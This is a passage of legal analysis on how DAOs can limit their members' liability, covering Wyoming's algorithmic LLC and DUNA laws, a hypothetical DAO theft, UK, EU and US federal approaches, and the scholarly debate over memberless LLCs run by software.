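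The Wyoming Legislature's codified rules allow a company managed by algorithms to form only if someone can update its smart contracts. A company built around Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools would probably not have qualified. The rule therefore favours keeping the kind of control that developers elsewhere have a legal reason to give up. In 2022 the state dropped the choice between management by members and management by algorithm, and companies must now state how far algorithms manage them (Wyoming Legislature, 2022). Tennessee and Utah passed their own versions in 2022 and 2023.

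An LLC suits a small group that can organise its paperwork, but is awkward for thousands of strangers who trade tokens every day. For them, the Wyoming Legislature passed the *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024). It allows at least 100 people to form an association by mutual consent, which a court may infer from their conduct. The association need not keep a list of members or appoint managers, whom the Act calls administrators. Unless its rules differ, anyone who buys a token with a vote becomes a member, and anyone who sells all of them resigns. Members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. a16z's general counsel, quoted in Blockworks' *Wyoming passes law to give DAOs a nonprofit legal framework*, said these rules keep DAOs "permissionless", meaning that nobody has to approve a newcomer.

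In return, the association must have a nonprofit purpose. It may run a profitable business, but it must spend the profit on that purpose and may not pay dividends. Lido's holders, for example, could not keep their power to share out the fees. The association may still pay members reasonable sums for their work, including voting, and may buy back its tokens. A buy-back can push up the token price, so members may still gain financially if the DAO does well.

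Uniswap is the best-known DAO to use this law, under which its holders adopted their wrapper, DUNI, in 2025.

The Wyoming Legislature (2026) amended the Act but kept the minimum of 100 members and the rules on liability. It also made clear that an administrator need not be a member, so Harbour's founder could be an administrator without owning tokens. The West Virginia Legislature's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* adopts the same basic rule on liability.

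### The same theft with a wrapper

Wyoming's 2024 Act defines membership much as Burns did. A member is anyone who may take part in choosing administrators or developing policy, whether or not they ever do. But under the Act, membership alone does not bring the personal liability that made his ruling alarming. The association is a legal entity separate from its members, and nobody owes its debts "merely because" they are a member or administrator or help to manage it. A judgment against the association is not by itself a judgment against a member.

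The association can also defend a lawsuit in its own name, which would have solved the problem that kept Ooki DAO's members out of court. A plaintiff may deliver the papers to the association's agent or an administrator, and may deliver them to an ordinary member only if neither can be served.

If Harbour had become such an association before the theft, it would still owe the customers $20 million and could pay $6 million from its treasury. None of the five participants would owe the remaining $14 million as members, but each could still be liable for wrongs they personally committed.

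| Participant | Liability for the DAO's debt | What could still make the participant pay |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | None | Carelessness with the key |
| Fund | None | Unlawfully selling or promoting the token, or knowingly helping the DAO to break financial rules |
| Delegate | None | Deceiving somebody, or voting to release assets that a court has frozen |
| Holder who voted once | None | Nothing in the facts given |
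| Holder who never voted | None | Nothing in the facts given |

The words "merely because" leave the founder at risk. Customers could sue the founder for negligence, but they would have to prove carelessness and persuade the court that the founder personally owed them a duty to protect the key. In the bZx case, Burns accepted such a duty only for the DAO. The association could agree to reimburse the founder, but that promise is worth little once the customers have emptied the treasury. Its rules may also limit what an administrator owes to the association and its members, except for such things as intentional harm or improper personal gain. But they cannot limit what the founder owes to a customer who never agreed to them.

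The Act deals with liability "in contract and tort", meaning broken agreements and civil wrongs such as negligence. It does not shield anyone from criminal law or from a federal statute that applies to them directly. The buyers of Compound's token, who allege that the investors themselves solicited sales, could make the same claim even if Compound had a wrapper. Roman Storm's conviction also did not depend on partnership law.

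The CFTC's argument about Ooki DAO's voters would be much weaker against Harbour's members. The agency relied on cases that make members of a profit-making association personally liable, but Harbour would be a nonprofit association under a statute that protects members from that liability. The CFTC could still pursue the founder or the fund for controlling the business or knowingly helping it break the law.

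A creditor might also challenge the wrapper itself. If Harbour had secretly paid its fees to token holders, the customers could argue that it was never a nonprofit association and that partnership law applied. The minimum of 100 members is another possible weakness, because the Act requires 100 persons and a blockchain shows only the number of wallets. An association that drops below 100 members becomes an ordinary Wyoming nonprofit association, with similar protection for members, if it meets the requirements. Otherwise it may dissolve. Nothing in the Act cancels debts that members owed as partners before they adopted the wrapper.

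Token holders in a DAO with no legal wrapper can partly protect themselves. Matsumura and Hopkins suggest owning the tokens through a limited liability company, and their law firm has designed insurance for people who invest or vote in DAOs. Both make sense for a fund with 8 million tokens, but someone with 500 would probably spend more on the company than on the tokens.

The wrapper leaves the customers worse off. Without it, they could have tried to collect the missing $14 million from the fund, but with it they bear the loss unless they can prove that a particular person did wrong. Company law puts an ordinary firm's customers in the same position, but they usually know that they are dealing with a company, and a lender that takes deposits normally has to hold reserves.

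### Britain, the European Union and Congress

The Law Commission concluded in 2024 that England and Wales did not yet need a special legal entity for DAOs, partly because people in the field disagreed about what it should look like. It thought the government could review whether company law leaves enough room for decisions made through software, and whether a new kind of nonprofit association with limited liability would be useful. For now, a DAO with no wrapper, like Harbour, could be a general partnership under English law too.

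The European Union's main regulation on crypto-assets exempts services provided in a fully decentralised way. Born and colleagues describe the Danish financial regulator's suggested principles for deciding which services qualify, based on who controls the software and how they share that control. Harbour would probably not qualify, because of the founder's key and the fund's votes. Even so, the exemption gives a DAO a reason to look as though nobody is in charge.

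In the United States, state law creates companies and associations, so federal bills mostly concern which regulator is responsible for a token. The House passed the most important one, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate then drafted its own version. The House text would treat participants in a "decentralized governance system" as separate persons unless they are under common control or have agreed to act together. It would also let such a system use a legal entity like Wyoming's association as long as nobody manages it centrally.

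That would help voters in a dispute over whether a whole DAO counts as one seller or one controlling group. It would help less against a customer's negligence claim, because the definition is written for the bill's own rules on securities and commodities. For a blockchain to count as mature, the House text also limits one person to 20% of the voting power. Harbour's fund has 8% of the tokens and 42% of the registered votes, so the result could depend on which figure a regulator used.

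### A company with nobody in it

All these rules assume that a DAO has members. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a company could exist without any. Someone forms an LLC whose operating agreement, the contract that governs it, requires it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder gives the company the program and some money, then resigns as its only member. If the company survives, it can own property and make contracts, and no human controls it.

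Many states use a model statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. He later described another way to avoid dissolution, in which two companies each become the only member of the other.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, thought Bayern was right about the law but that the result was dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is the greatest advantage. Governments would struggle to stop them because they seldom know who controls the companies they register. If one state or country changed its law, a company could also move its registration to another, and places that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict.

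Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the LLC statutes and that they do not allow this. His objection is strong. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, and when the last one leaves it is hard to say whose agreement it is. Judges also tend to avoid readings that the legislature plainly never intended, and these statutes refer to members throughout. The two-company arrangement is harder to dismiss because each company has a member on paper.

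Wyoming's laws would make the trick harder but perhaps not impossible. The 2021 law requires a member, though the bill's working draft included a note for legislators to consider whether an entity could hold a membership interest in a DAO run by algorithms (Wyoming Legislature, 2020). If an entity can, two such DAOs could own each other. The 2024 Act requires 100 members, but its definition of a person includes corporations and other legal entities. One organiser could therefore set up 100 companies and have them join, although a court might well decide that companies created by one person had not joined by mutual consent.

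LoPucki's fear about crime also looks overstated as long as the organiser is alive and identifiable. Setting up a program to commit crimes is usually itself a crime, and the Dutch judges who convicted Alexey Pertsev relied heavily on how he and his co-founders had designed Tornado Cash. Human criminals can already hide behind shell companies.

The harder case is a program that its organiser set up honestly and that causes harm years later. Suppose software controlled the companies that owned all of Harbour's tokens, and the founder had destroyed the key and retired. The customers could sue Harbour and serve its agent, but they could collect only what a court could seize, which might not include digital currency that only the program can move. The founder would be the only person left to sue, and only for actions taken before leaving.
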